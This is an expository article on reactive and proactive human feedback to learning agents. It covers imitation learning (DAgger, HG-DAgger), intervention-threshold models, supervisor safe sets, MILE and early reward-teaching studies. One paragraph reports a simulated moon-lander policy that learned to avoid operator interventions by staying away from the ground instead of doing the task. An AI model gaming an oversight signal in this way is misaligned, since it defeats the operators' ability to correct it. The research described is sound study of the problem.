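# Proactive Human Feedback to Autonomous Agents

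## Reactive and proactive feedback to a learning agent

Human feedback to a learning agent is any signal from a person that can change how the agent behaves later, such as a score, a spoken correction or a few seconds of manual control. An agent here is a system that acts repeatedly in an environment, such as a robot arm, a self-driving car or a program that writes and runs code. The operator is the person who watches the agent and can correct it, rate it or take control. Feedback is reactive when the operator responds to something the agent has already done, and proactive when the operator responds to something they expect it to do.

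Suppose a car that is learning to drive is travelling along a two-lane road at 15 metres per second, and a truck is parked in its lane sixty metres ahead. The car's state at any moment includes its position in the lane, heading, speed and distance to the truck. Its action is what it does next, such as setting a steering angle and a speed. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. It is usually a neural network and is usually written π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. An operator sits in the car with a second steering wheel and a brake.

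### Forms of feedback

The operator can give the car several kinds of feedback. A rating scores what the car did, perhaps as a thumbs down or three out of five. Ratings can be much finer. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue et al., 2026), a survey of roughly 150 ways of judging robot behaviour, describes reward sketching, in which a person draws a curve between 0 and 1 along the timeline of a recorded run to show how far the robot had got at each frame. To give a preference, the operator watches two recorded drives past the truck and picks the better one. In a correction, the operator tells the car what it should have done instead ("pull out earlier"). In a takeover, or intervention, the operator grabs the wheel, drives round the truck and hands control back.

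The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) classes ratings and preferences as evaluative feedback, which concerns how well the agent performs, and distinguishes them from corrective feedback, which concerns how to do better. Corrective feedback gives more direct information about the policy but requires more human supervision. Takeovers contain both kinds. The operator's steering demonstrates what to do, and the decision to step in implies that the car's own action was worse. A training method can use that implied judgement to build preference pairs, each of which records that one action is better than another in the same state.

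### Behaviour cloning and compounding error

The simplest way to teach the car is behaviour cloning. A human drives, a computer records the states and the human's actions, and a standard learning algorithm fits a policy that predicts the action from the state. A competent driver never ends up three metres behind a parked truck at full speed, so the recordings don't show what to do there. When the cloned policy makes a small mistake, the car drifts into a state that the human would not have reached, and its next decisions are worse because nothing in the training data resembles that state. The difference between the states in the training data and the states that the agent meets when it acts is called distribution shift, and the process by which small mistakes lead to larger ones is called compounding error.

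*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from a worst-case bound on this effect. If a cloned policy errs with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes in expectation over T steps. One factor of T arises because the policy can err at any step, and the other because a single early error can spoil all the remaining steps. At five steering decisions a second, twenty seconds of driving involves 100 decisions. If ε is 0.001, the expected number of mistakes would be 0.1 if errors had no after-effects, while the bound allows up to 10.

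The same paper gives two examples from video games. In a kart-racing game on a track floating in space, a cloned policy kept falling off. More laps of expert driving did not help, because the expert's laps were all much alike and none showed how to recover. In a *Super Mario* game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The cloned Mario would end up pressed against an obstacle, a position absent from the expert's data, and stay there.

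### DAgger and HG-DAgger

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It runs in rounds:

1. Let the current policy drive, and record the states it gets itself into.
2. Have the expert label each of those states with the action that the expert would have taken.
3. Add the labelled states to all the earlier data and train the next policy on the whole collection.

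The data now cover the learner's own mistakes. In the racing game, each round was one lap, about 1,000 data points, and after fifteen rounds the kart no longer fell off. Given enough rounds, Ross and colleagues bound the extra cost relative to the expert by about uTε, where ε is now the error on states that the learner visits and u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can undo any mistake within a few steps, as when a car is half a metre off its line, u is small and the cost grows with T instead of T². If mistakes are irreversible, as when a car has crashed into a truck, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that the improved bound also depends on some policy being able to achieve low error at the visited states.

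Whether an expert's presence during training saves data is less settled than these results suggest. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, traced part of the T² problem to the way the older analysis measured errors. They trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. If the expert is deterministic and the learner can represent its policy, behaviour cloning then needs a number of demonstrations that grows only linearly with T, and without further assumptions no interactive method can do better. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, replied that a supervisor's effort is better measured in labelled states than in whole demonstrations. By that measure, interactive labelling provably does better, so long as mistakes are easy to recover from and an interactive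 label does not take too much more effort than a recorded one. On several of their simulated control tasks, it matched or beat behaviour cloning with half the labels.

Steering is also a harder case than the one Foster and colleagues analysed, because a steering angle is continuous. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a physical system that naturally damps out disturbances. The result covers every algorithm that learns a smooth, deterministic policy from expert recordings alone. Policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid this growth, as can policies trained on sufficiently varied demonstrations. For a car, then, the argument for collecting data interactively looks reasonably strong, but it doesn't address what happens to the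 car while the data is being collected.

What happens to the car is the weak point of DAgger with a human expert. A half-trained policy does the driving. In the purest version the human turns a wheel that is connected to nothing, since the computer records the human's actions and never executes them. In the mixed version a weighted coin toss at every time step decides whose action counts, which to the human feels like a lag in the steering, and people tend to over-correct for lag. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, fixed this by letting the human decide when to take over (HG stands for "human-gated"). The policy drives until the expert sees that the car has entered an unsafe region. The expert takes the wheel, steers back to safety with full control, and then returns control to the policy. Only these recovery stretches go into the training data. In symbols, the executed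 action is

g(x) · π_H(x) + (1 − g(x)) · π_N(o)

where π_H is the human, π_N is the learner (the "novice"), o is what the learner's sensors report of the state x, and g(x) is 1 when the human judges x to be outside the set of safe states and 0 otherwise.

In their task, which was close to the running example, a car had to weave between stationary cars placed about every thirty metres on a two-lane road. All methods started with a policy cloned from 10,000 expert labels and added about 2,000 labels in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became erratic in the later rounds as the policy's share of control grew. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the perceived lag was spoiling the labels by then. On a real vehicle driving among simulated obstacles, behaviour cloning left the road six times and collided once, DAgger left the road once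 and collided once, and HG-DAgger did neither. They warn that there was too little driving for these counts to mean much.

The moments when people took over also helped identify dangerous states. Kelly and colleagues used a group of networks as the learner and recorded how much the networks disagreed at each takeover. They used the average of the last quarter of those values as a danger threshold. In simulation, the trained policy collided about twelve times as often per metre when it started from states where disagreement was above the threshold as from states where it was below.

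HG-DAgger is still the standard for comparison, and *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a main baseline. Its main limitation appears in a footnote by Kelly and colleagues, who consider it unsuitable wherever the human cannot quickly identify an unsafe situation and react to it. For example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second reaches a truck sixty metres ahead in four seconds. Braking takes perhaps fifteen metres on a dry road, and the car travels another fifteen during a second of reaction time, so an operator who first sees a sign of trouble at sixty metres has about two seconds to decide. The interval from the first sign of a coming error to the last moment at which someone can prevent it is called the lead time. An operator who waits until the car is visibly in an unsafe region uses up most of it.

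### What makes feedback proactive

Feedback is reactive when it responds to behaviour the agent has already executed, and proactive when it responds to behaviour the operator expects. If the car pulls out late and cuts across the lane marking, and the operator then takes the wheel, the feedback is reactive. If the operator knows that this policy tends to detect stationary vehicles late, and takes the wheel at sixty metres while the car is still driving well, the feedback is proactive. The expectation might come from the operator's mental model of the car, from a signal (the indicator has not come on), or from a preview, which is a display of the path the car is about to take.

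*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) uses the same two words differently. It surveyed 141 papers and sorted feedback along nine dimensions, one of which, "engagement", concerns who starts the exchange. Feedback is proactive if the person offers it unasked, and reactive if the person is answering a query from the system. In the paper's example of a household robot, telling the robot to stop and fetch the vacuum cleaner first is proactive, and filling in a one-to-five rating on request is reactive. The distinction matters for training because when people comment only if they feel like it, silence may mean approval, and the moments they choose to comment on are not a random sample of what the agent does.

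The two distinctions cut across each other:

| | About executed behaviour | About expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Operator starts the exchange | The car crosses the lane marking and the operator takes the wheel | The car is driving well, but the operator expects it to miss the truck and brakes |
| Agent starts the exchange | After the trip the car requests a score from one to five | The car signals that it may not get past the truck and requests help before it reaches it |

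The vocabularies give opposite labels in two of the four cells. A takeover under HG-DAgger is unsolicited, so Metz and colleagues would call it proactive, but it is reactive by the definition given here. The reverse holds for AIM, a method from *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025). AIM trains a function to estimate how likely a human would be to step in, and requests help before the mistake it predicts. The human's response is therefore solicited, and it concerns a mistake that has not yet happened.

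Metz and colleagues have a dimension that comes closer, "target actuality", which separates feedback on observed behaviour from feedback on hypothetical cases. It doesn't quite match the distinction between reactive and proactive feedback. A forecast drawn on a screen comes from the agent's real policy and the operator sees it, but the agent never carried it out. Their hypothetical category mostly covers demonstrations, imagined examples and general rules.

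*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), an interview study of 17 software developers who work with coding agents, uses the terms in a third way. It calls oversight preventative when the developer configures the agent before giving it a task, proactive when the developer and agent plan together, reactive during execution and evaluative afterwards. The label depends on the stage of the job, so stopping a running agent just before it deletes a file still counts as reactive.

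### Borderline cases

The hardest case for a definition based on executed and expected behaviour is probably the most common one. The car begins to drift towards the edge of its lane, and the operator brakes before it crashes. The feedback is reactive, even though it prevents the accident, because the drift prompted it and the definition depends on the agent's behaviour, not on the harm. But this is a bit strained, since the operator presumably brakes because a drifting car tends to go on drifting. If the operator would not have braked when certain that the car was about to straighten out, the feedback was partly a response to expected behaviour.

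Real takeovers seem to mix reactive and proactive feedback, and papers draw the line between them in different places. Wan and colleagues describe a supervisor who takes over when the policy is about to act incorrectly, which is after a danger could be anticipated but before an error is observed. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks. Their takeovers tended to follow a stretch in which progress had stalled or reversed, so they were mostly reactive. In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, operators in the "reactive" condition could step in when an error occurred or appeared likely, while those in the "proactive" condition wore a headset that displayed the robot's forecast motion. The two conditions therefore differ in whether operators had this preview, and they differ in timing only to the extent that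 the preview made people act earlier.

Vetoing a proposed action is easier because the operator only has to predict its consequences, not guess the action itself. If the car displays "changing lane now" and the operator refuses, the feedback is proactive because the lane change has not happened, whether or not the car asked for permission.

Editing an agent's plan, as when a developer deletes a step that a coding agent has listed, is proactive to the extent that the agent then follows the plan. The agent may not follow it, yet *Waypoint* (2026), which presents a tool for reviewing such plans, cites interviews in which developers sometimes assumed that the agent would.

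An operator can also set rules in advance, such as "keep a metre and a half from parked vehicles". Metz and colleagues count rules as descriptive feedback. If the operator wrote the rule before the car had moved, and with no particular behaviour of this car in mind, it is better seen as part of the task description than as proactive feedback. If the operator wrote it after watching the car squeeze past three vans, it is reactive, although it governs only future driving.

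### Three questions about anticipation

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) argue in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* that anticipation reduces the amount of data an agent needs. They object that HG-DAgger trains the agent only at the states where the human took over, so the agent repeats the same mistake a few steps later and the human has to correct it again. If the human intervenes based on a forecast, the training method can apply that one judgement to several forecast states. However, the right action may have changed by the time the agent reaches those states.

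Proactive feedback will almost certainly prevent accidents while the agent is still learning if the operator predicts errors well and has enough time to act. An operator who predicts badly will miss some errors and also intervene unnecessarily, for example by taking the wheel from a car that would have steered around a truck on its own.

Taking over before an error could make the resulting policy more or less dependable once the operator has gone. Jiang and colleagues point out that a takeover after an error records the recovery along with the task, and that a policy trained on many recoveries may start performing them when there is nothing to recover from. Earlier takeovers keep the data cleaner, but they also keep the agent out of dangerous states. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the corrections then come from states unlike those the agent would reach by itself. The same mismatch left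 Mario stuck against the wall, and DAgger fixed it by letting the learner get into trouble. An operator who always keeps the car away from the truck may therefore not teach it what to do when it gets too close.

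## Formal models of when an operator steps in

### Lead time and the length of a preview

To prevent a crash, an operator has to foresee it early enough to react and still leave the car room to stop. Suppose the car is again travelling at 15 metres per second towards a parked truck. An operator who needs 1.2 seconds to notice the danger and press the brake uses up 18 metres. Braking at 7 m/s² takes v²/2a, or 225/14, which is about 16 metres. The last moment to brake therefore comes 1.1 seconds before the car would reach the truck, and the operator has to start reacting 1.2 seconds before that. In total, they must foresee the crash about 2.3 seconds ahead. The general formula is

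t_r + v / 2a

where t_r is the reaction time, v the speed and a the deceleration. At 30 metres per second the answer rises to 3.3 seconds. The 1.2 seconds is only illustrative, and people who have been watching passively often take longer to take over.

A one-second preview first shows the collision when the truck is 15 metres away, and the car hits the truck at full speed before the operator has touched the brake. A two-second preview leaves 12 metres for braking, which slows the car only to about half its original speed before it hits the truck. If the policy picks five actions a second, the preview horizon H has to be at least 12 steps, and more if the operator needs time to work out what the display means.

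Aircraft designers have long had to build human delay into their forecasts. Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how TCAS projects the results of climbing and of descending, assuming that the pilot does nothing for the first five seconds. The system then chooses the direction that leaves more vertical separation, and the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that leaves enough.

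### The intervention threshold

A longer preview buys time, but the forecast becomes less certain. If the forecast of the car's heading is wrong by two degrees, its predicted position is off by half a metre after one second and by two metres after four. Half a metre will rarely decide whether the car clears the truck. Two metres is more than half the width of a lane, so a four-second forecast will show some collisions that were never going to happen. (Forecast error also matters in training, where it enters the error bound that Cai and colleagues derive.)

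Whether to act on an uncertain forecast depends on what each mistake costs. In the simplest model, the operator should step in when

p × C_fail > C_int

where p is the forecast probability of failure, C_fail the cost of a failure and C_int the cost of intervening. Dividing by C_fail gives a threshold for p. If a takeover costs 1 unit of effort and lost practice, and a crash costs 50, the operator should step in whenever p is above 2%. If the truck is a cardboard cut-out and hitting it costs 2, the threshold is 50%.

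Now suppose the car approaches 100 parked trucks and would hit ten of them if no one intervened. Four seconds before the car reaches a truck, all the approaches look alike, so p is 10% each time. By 2.5 seconds before, the car has begun to pull out in 80 approaches, all of them safe. In the other 20 it is still heading straight for the truck and would hit it in ten, so p is 50%. With a threshold of 2%, an operator who decides at four seconds takes over all 100 times, and 90 of those takeovers are unnecessary. An operator who waits until 2.5 seconds takes over 20 times, and only ten are unnecessary.

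The simple threshold goes wrong at four seconds because it compares taking over now with never taking over. Winder and Kuchar's *Hazard Avoidance Alerting with Markov Decision Processes* treats an alert as one choice in a sequence, and lists allowing for later opportunities to act as a benefit of its method. However, waiting is better only if the operator can still act reliably later. At 2.5 seconds, the operator has 0.2 seconds to spare. If they are too slow in one of the ten dangerous approaches, the total loss from waiting is 20 + 50 = 70, still less than the 100 from taking over early every time. If they are too slow in two, the loss rises to 120, and taking over early every time becomes the better policy.

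Aviation engineers faced the same trade-off. According to Katz and colleagues, TCAS has issued many nuisance alerts as air traffic has become denser, which can distract pilots and reduce their trust in the system. TCAS runs on hand-written rules, and changing them can affect both the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that are hard to predict. For its successor, ACAS X, engineers instead computed an alerting policy that balances safety against nuisance alerts.

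Parents may reason in a similar way when deciding whether to take over a task from a struggling child. Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) modelled this decision in *When Bayesians take over* and concluded that it depends on how likely the parent thinks the child is to succeed and on a judgement of utility. They compared the model with real parents and children only qualitatively.

### Supervisor safe sets

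The threshold does not specify how an operator arrives at p. In *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018) proposed that supervisors mentally simulate the robot's motion and step in when the robot seems about to leave the set of states they think are safe.

The idea of a safe set comes from reachability analysis, a branch of control theory. The analysis starts from a "keep-out" set, such as every position in which the car overlaps the truck. A state is safe if the car can stay out of the keep-out set by steering or braking, whatever disturbances occur. All other states are unsafe, including those in which the car hasn't hit the truck yet but is no longer guaranteed to avoid it. If the car is travelling at 15 metres per second and can only brake, the boundary between safe and unsafe states is about 16 metres from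 the truck. A function V(x) gives the safety margin in each state x, which is how close the car would come to the truck with the best possible steering and braking under the worst possible disturbances. V is negative where a collision can't be ruled out.

A supervisor has their own version of this function, V_S, based on their beliefs about how the car moves. They intervene when V_S(x) falls to some margin μ, with slight random variation between occasions. If they believe the car brakes at 5 m/s² when it really brakes at 7, they put the boundary at 22.5 metres instead of 16. They will then take over from a car that was about to brake safely at 18 metres. McPherson and colleagues call this a false positive, an unnecessary intervention caused by a wrong mental model of the car's abilities.

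A supervisor's beliefs can be estimated from where they intervene. The algorithm that McPherson and colleagues used computes V under each of a library of possible beliefs about how sharply the robot can turn. It keeps the belief under which V varies least across the recorded interventions, since a consistent supervisor should always step in at about the same margin. The average V at those interventions, under that belief, is the estimate of μ.

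They tested this on twelve people supervising simulated vehicles, and analysed the results of eleven. Each participant first drove a vehicle with the keyboard for a minute, then watched vehicles head towards obstacles and marked where they would intervene. Finally, they supervised teams of vehicles crossing a screen with ten obstacles on it. A vehicle had an 80% chance of detecting an obstacle and going round it. Otherwise it would crash unless the participant removed the obstacle, which lost them half as many points as a crash. On points alone, removing an obstacle was therefore worthwhile only if the vehicle was more than 50% likely to have missed it. Since that chance was 20% for any given obstacle, participants did best to leave an obstacle in place until the vehicle's motion suggested that it had missed it.

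The Standard team turned away from obstacles at the last safe moment, on the boundary of the true safe set. The Learned team turned at the boundary estimated for each participant, and the Conservative team turned as if every obstacle were twice its real size.

| Team | False positives per trial | As a share of Standard | Share predicted from the marked interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.54 | 100% | 100% |
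| Learned | 7.31 | 58% | 55% |
| Conservative | 4.68 | 37% | 29% |

The predictions in the last column come from counting how many of the 440 marked interventions lay in states that each team might still drive through. They are fairly close to the results, which is decent evidence that people have a boundary in mind and carry it over from one task to another. There is less evidence that robots need to fit their behaviour to the individual supervisor, and it may be mostly enough for them to turn away early enough for anyone to see. The Learned team caused significantly fewer false positives than the Standard team, but the Conservative team caused fewer still, though not significantly. Participants had no clear preference between the Learned and Conservative teams, and they did not trust the Learned team significantly more than the Standard team.

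### How MILE models an intervention

A safe set describes what a robot is still able to do. But a car that could easily stop in time may not do so, and an operator who knows its habits can act on them. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, short for Model-based Intervention Learning, put the operator's prediction of the robot's next action at the centre of their model. They assume that the operator has to decide without seeing that action, because a robot can't realistically announce each movement and wait for a reply. If the operator would take action a_h in state s, the probability that they intervene is

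Φ( Q(s, a_h) − E[Q(s, a_r)] − c )

The terms are as follows:

- Q(s, a_h) is the value of the operator's own action, meaning the total future reward to be expected after taking it.
- E[Q(s, a_r)] is the average value of the actions the operator expects from the robot, each weighted by its probability under the operator's mental model.
- c is the effort of intervening. If taking over is hard work, the operator will only do it for a large improvement.
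- Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. It gives 16% at −1, 50% at 0, 84% at 1 and 98% at 2.

The operator is a "noisy" expert who takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q), so better actions are more likely, but the operator sometimes makes mistakes. The overall probability of an intervention is the average of the formula over the actions the operator might take.

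In the example that Korkmaz and Bıyık give, a household robot is moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. The operator will probably step in, and will be less inclined to if the jar is plastic. For some illustrative numbers, let going round the jar be worth 10 and going straight on be worth 2 if the jar is glass and 8 if it is plastic. The operator would go round, c is 2, and the operator thinks the robot is equally likely to go round or straight on. With the glass jar, the expected value of the robot's action is 6, so the formula gives Φ(10 − 6 − 2) = Φ(2), or 98%. With the plastic jar, it gives Φ(10 − 9 − 2) = Φ(−1), or 16%. (Allowing for the chance that the operator would also go straight on lowers the second figure to 14%.)

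This is the threshold rule with noise added. The operator expects to lose 0.5 × 8 = 4 by leaving the robot alone near the glass jar, which is more than the effort of 2, and 0.5 × 2 = 1 by leaving it alone near the plastic one, which is less.

Now suppose the robot actually goes straight on half the time, but the operator has seen a few good runs and believes it will go round 95% of the time.

| Jar | Operator's belief that the robot will go round | Expected value of the robot's action | Probability of intervening |
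|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 50% (correct) | 6 | 98% |
| Plastic | 50% (correct) | 9 | 16% |
| Glass | 95% (wrong) | 9.6 | 5% |
| Plastic | 95% (wrong) | 9.9 | 3% |

The operator now almost never saves the glass jar, even though they know exactly how bad it would be to break it. The operator can also make the reverse mistake. If the robot always goes round but the operator thinks there is only a 50% chance that it will, they will intervene 98% of the time near a glass jar, always unnecessarily.

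### Training the policy and the mental model together

A robot that wants to learn from these interventions has two unknowns, namely the operator's policy and the operator's mental model. Korkmaz and Bıyık represent each with a neural network. They don't need to know Q, because an operator who picks actions in proportion to exp(Q) reveals the differences in value through the probabilities:

ln π_h(a | s) − ln π_h(a′ | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

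In the glass-jar example, the operator is about 3,000 times as likely to go round as to go straight on. The natural logarithm of 3,000 is about 8, which is the difference in value between the two actions. The probability of an intervention can therefore be written using only the two networks and c.

Training minimises the sum of two losses with equal weights. The first measures how badly the two networks predict whether the operator intervened at each time step, and it adjusts both. The second measures how little probability the policy network gives to the operator's actions during takeovers, and it adjusts only the policy. The robot then acts with the updated policy under the operator's supervision, and the cycle repeats. After training, the mental model is no longer needed.

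The first loss treats time steps without an intervention, which HG-DAgger discards, as evidence that the operator expected the robot's action to be good enough. Suppose the robot can't tell whether a jar is glass or plastic and starts with even odds. An operator with the correct mental model would refrain from intervening 2% of the time if the jar were glass and 84% if it were plastic. A single step without an intervention therefore shifts the odds to about 37 to 1 in favour of plastic.

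The same inference fails badly with the overconfident operator, who lets the robot continue about 95% of the time with glass and 97% with plastic. Their inaction is therefore almost no evidence of which material the jar is made of. A robot that assumed the operator's mental model was correct would still put the odds at 37 to 1 and learn to go straight on. In principle, fitting the mental model to the data could correct for this. But operators can produce much the same record whether they rarely intervene because the robot does well or because they overrate it, so training might not distinguish the two cases.

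*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows that how much a lack of intervention reveals also depends on the operator's rule for stepping in. Only the best policy avoids being stopped if the operator stops every action that differs from the best one, but many policies, including useless ones, avoid it if the operator stops only one particular mistake. In a simulated moon landing, the supervisor intervened whenever the craft descended too fast near the ground, and a method trained only to avoid interventions learned to stay away from the ground. The paper's remedy is to keep the new policy close to an earlier one that was already partly competent at the task. MILE is less prone to this problem because it also copies what the operator does during takeovers.

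### Tests of MILE

Korkmaz and Bıyık first ran MILE on four simulated tasks: landing on the moon and using a robot arm to open a drawer, insert a peg and press a button. After a single round of training, it had the best results on all four, tying with three other methods on the landing and one on the peg. On the drawer and peg tasks, they also trained in 20 rounds of one episode each. Within ten rounds, MILE matched the success rate of the expert that supplied the interventions, and then passed it. HG-DAgger and the other methods mostly did not reach the expert's rate.

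These comparisons favour MILE because the operators were simulated too, and MILE's own formula determined when they took over. Each operator was a trained expert policy, with a mental model built from 100 recorded runs of the robot it was supervising. MILE learned quickly from these operators, but the results don't show whether people behave as its formula predicts.

The real-robot test is better evidence. A robot arm had to push an eight-sided block through a matching hole in a wooden box, with very little clearance. Its starting policy, cloned from 120 human demonstrations, could not complete the task. A person then supervised the robot with a games controller for three runs per round. After four rounds, or twelve runs, it succeeded 80% of the time, while the other imitation methods made little progress.

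Korkmaz and Bıyık then asked ten people to supervise the same task, to find out how well the formula predicted real interventions. Each participant first watched three runs of the starting policy to get some idea of what to expect. They then intervened about 30–40% of the time. MILE predicted their interventions better than a rule that always predicted no intervention, and better than a neural network trained on the earlier rounds. The rule is a weak baseline because it never identifies an intervention, although it is right 60–70% of the time. Beating the network is more impressive, though a network with no built-in structure is at a disadvantage when it has only a few runs to learn from.

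Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) point out in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* that the MILE study did not test whether people decide in the way its formula describes. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge two related limits. MILE assumes that the operator's mental model is accurate, and they leave the effect of inaccurate models to future work. MILE also considers only the current state, whereas a real operator may watch for a while, or allow a recoverable failure, before taking over.

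### Operators who wait

Later studies suggest that the second limit matters. Participants in a study by Teegavarapu and colleagues tended to take over after progress had stalled. The researchers trained a near-optimal policy for each task and used it to score the robot's actions against the best available action. The robot's actions were hardly any worse when people took over than when they left it alone. The researchers therefore measured progress as the change in state value over the last few steps, and proposed a model in which people are likely to intervene if progress is below a threshold and unlikely to otherwise.

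On held-out data, the progress model identified 61% of the moments when people were intervening, against 45% for a model based on how bad the current action was. Neither was precise. When the progress model predicted an intervention, it was right 17.5% of the time, compared with 11% for the other model. The comparison counts against models based only on the present moment, but it did not include MILE, whose formula allows for effort and the operator's expectations.

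Wang and colleagues studied a much larger group. They had 120 people watch a robot arm put shaped blocks into holes and push the arm whenever they liked, which happened in 3,585 of 7,435 trials. A model given seven features of the arm's motion predicted the timing of these corrections better than one given only a measure of efficiency. The team concludes that people respond to the history of the motion and not just to its current state. That may be true, but both models had access to the history, so the comparison mainly shows that people care about more than efficiency. In the team's earlier analysis of the experiment, people tended to step in sooner when the robot seemed more competent. This finding is harder to reconcile with MILE, whose formula implies that an operator who expects better actions should intervene less.

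Some operators deliberately wait before stepping in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), a study of people supervising an exploring robot, one participant gave the robot a certain amount of time to solve a problem before intervening, and novices looked for clear signs such as the robot stopping. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) describes such waiting as a tolerance for accumulated error. In its model, the operator adds up the cost of the agent's mistakes over a recent window of perhaps 30 time steps and intervenes when the total passes a threshold α. A distracted or trusting operator has a high α and steps in late.

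An agent learns less when the operator intervenes late. Zhu and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger on three datasets of equal size that differed only in how late the interventions came. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones. Their explanation is that an operator who grabs the controls just before a robot hits a tree teaches it to avoid trees, but not to stay on the path. A program decided when to intervene, so the delays were more regular than a person's would be.

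These findings don't necessarily conflict with models in which operators look ahead. A robot that has made no progress for ten seconds will probably make none in the next ten, so operators can base a forecast on a stall. Waiting is also riskier in some tasks than in others. When a simulated arm fumbles a can, letting it try again takes a few seconds and shows the operator whether it can recover, but an operator who waits when a car is 34 metres from a truck has no time left to brake. If people weigh these risks even roughly, they should intervene late at a tabletop and early on a road. None of these studies varied the consequences of failure within a single task, which would be the most direct test of this explanation.

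## How people teaching an agent already give feedback on its next actions

Operators can't always control an agent directly. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, and a person can take part by giving the reward, for example by pressing a button. Standard algorithms assume that each reward is for something the agent has already done, but researchers who watched people teach this way found that some rewards were for what the agent was about to do.

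### Rewards in *Sophie's Kitchen*

The main early evidence comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), in which Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The participants could teach Sophie only by dragging the mouse to send a reward between −1 and 1, which they could do at any time. They could not control Sophie or tell it what to do. Clicking on an object while sending a reward marked the reward as being about that object. The software recorded these clicks, but the learning algorithm ignored them.

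If people had used the clicks as feedback on Sophie's last action, they would have clicked on the object Sophie had just used. Eight participants did so less than half the time. Thomaz and colleagues also looked at rewards for an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while Sophie was facing it. No step of the recipe ends with an empty bowl on the shelf, so a positive reward for one only makes sense as a hint to pick it up. Fifteen of the 18 participants gave rewards to these empty objects. In interviews, many said they had used clicks to show Sophie which object to use next.

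This is good evidence that people want to give guidance, but it doesn't show how often they would use a plain reward button to do so. Pointing at an object is a natural way to indicate "this one next", so the clicking feature may have encouraged people to give guidance. Some participants also said they hadn't understood how Sophie interpreted the clicks.

Sophie's algorithm, Q-learning, had no way to interpret a hint. It keeps an estimate of Q(s, a), the value of each action in each state. After each action, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward r that it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′:

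Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 0.3 × [ r + 0.75 × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Suppose all the estimates are zero and Sophie has just put the spoon back on the shelf. The teacher rewards the empty bowl with +1, hoping that Sophie will pick it up. This raises the estimate for putting the spoon back to 0.3, even though the teacher did not mean to praise that action. The estimate for picking up the bowl stays at zero.

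All but one of the participants succeeded in teaching the task anyway, partly because they adapted. Many clicked on objects at first but stopped when they noticed that it made no difference. About 70% of all rewards were positive, and most participants gave mainly positive rewards even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still getting most things wrong. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage Sophie, or gave up on negative rewards because they produced no visible reaction. Using rewards as hints could also have raised the share of positive ones, since people are more likely to point out the right object than all the wrong ones.

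### A separate channel for guidance

Thomaz and colleagues' remedy is to give teachers a second mouse button. The left button still sends rewards, and the right button marks an object. If the teacher marks an object just before Sophie chooses its next action, Sophie tries to choose an action that involves it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, a separate paper with the same main title, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) tested a version of Sophie modified to accept guidance in a second user study and reported significant improvements on several measures of learning.

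Some of the improvement presumably comes from keeping hints out of the reward signal. But guidance also gives an agent more information than approval or disapproval alone. It narrows Sophie's choice to a few sensible actions, so Sophie spends less time on useless ones.

The researchers also wanted Sophie to give teachers some warning of its next action. Before acting, Sophie looked back and forth between the objects it was considering, and did so for longer when it was uncertain. (Later research on "legible" motion similarly aims to design movements that reveal a robot's goal early.) *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015) reports that the gaze led teachers to give less redundant guidance but did not further improve Sophie's learning. The project's own summary, MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, nevertheless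 recommends using gaze to show intended actions.

### How TAMER assigns credit

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argued that human reward differs from the reward that standard algorithms expect. A trainer who presses "good" has already considered where the action will lead. Their method, TAMER (short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), therefore treats each press as a complete judgement of a recent action. The agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the reward the trainer would give, and it picks the action with the highest prediction. It makes no attempt to add up future rewards. When the trainer presses nothing, it learns nothing, because the trainer may not be paying attention. (MILE, by contrast, treats a lack of intervention as evidence.)

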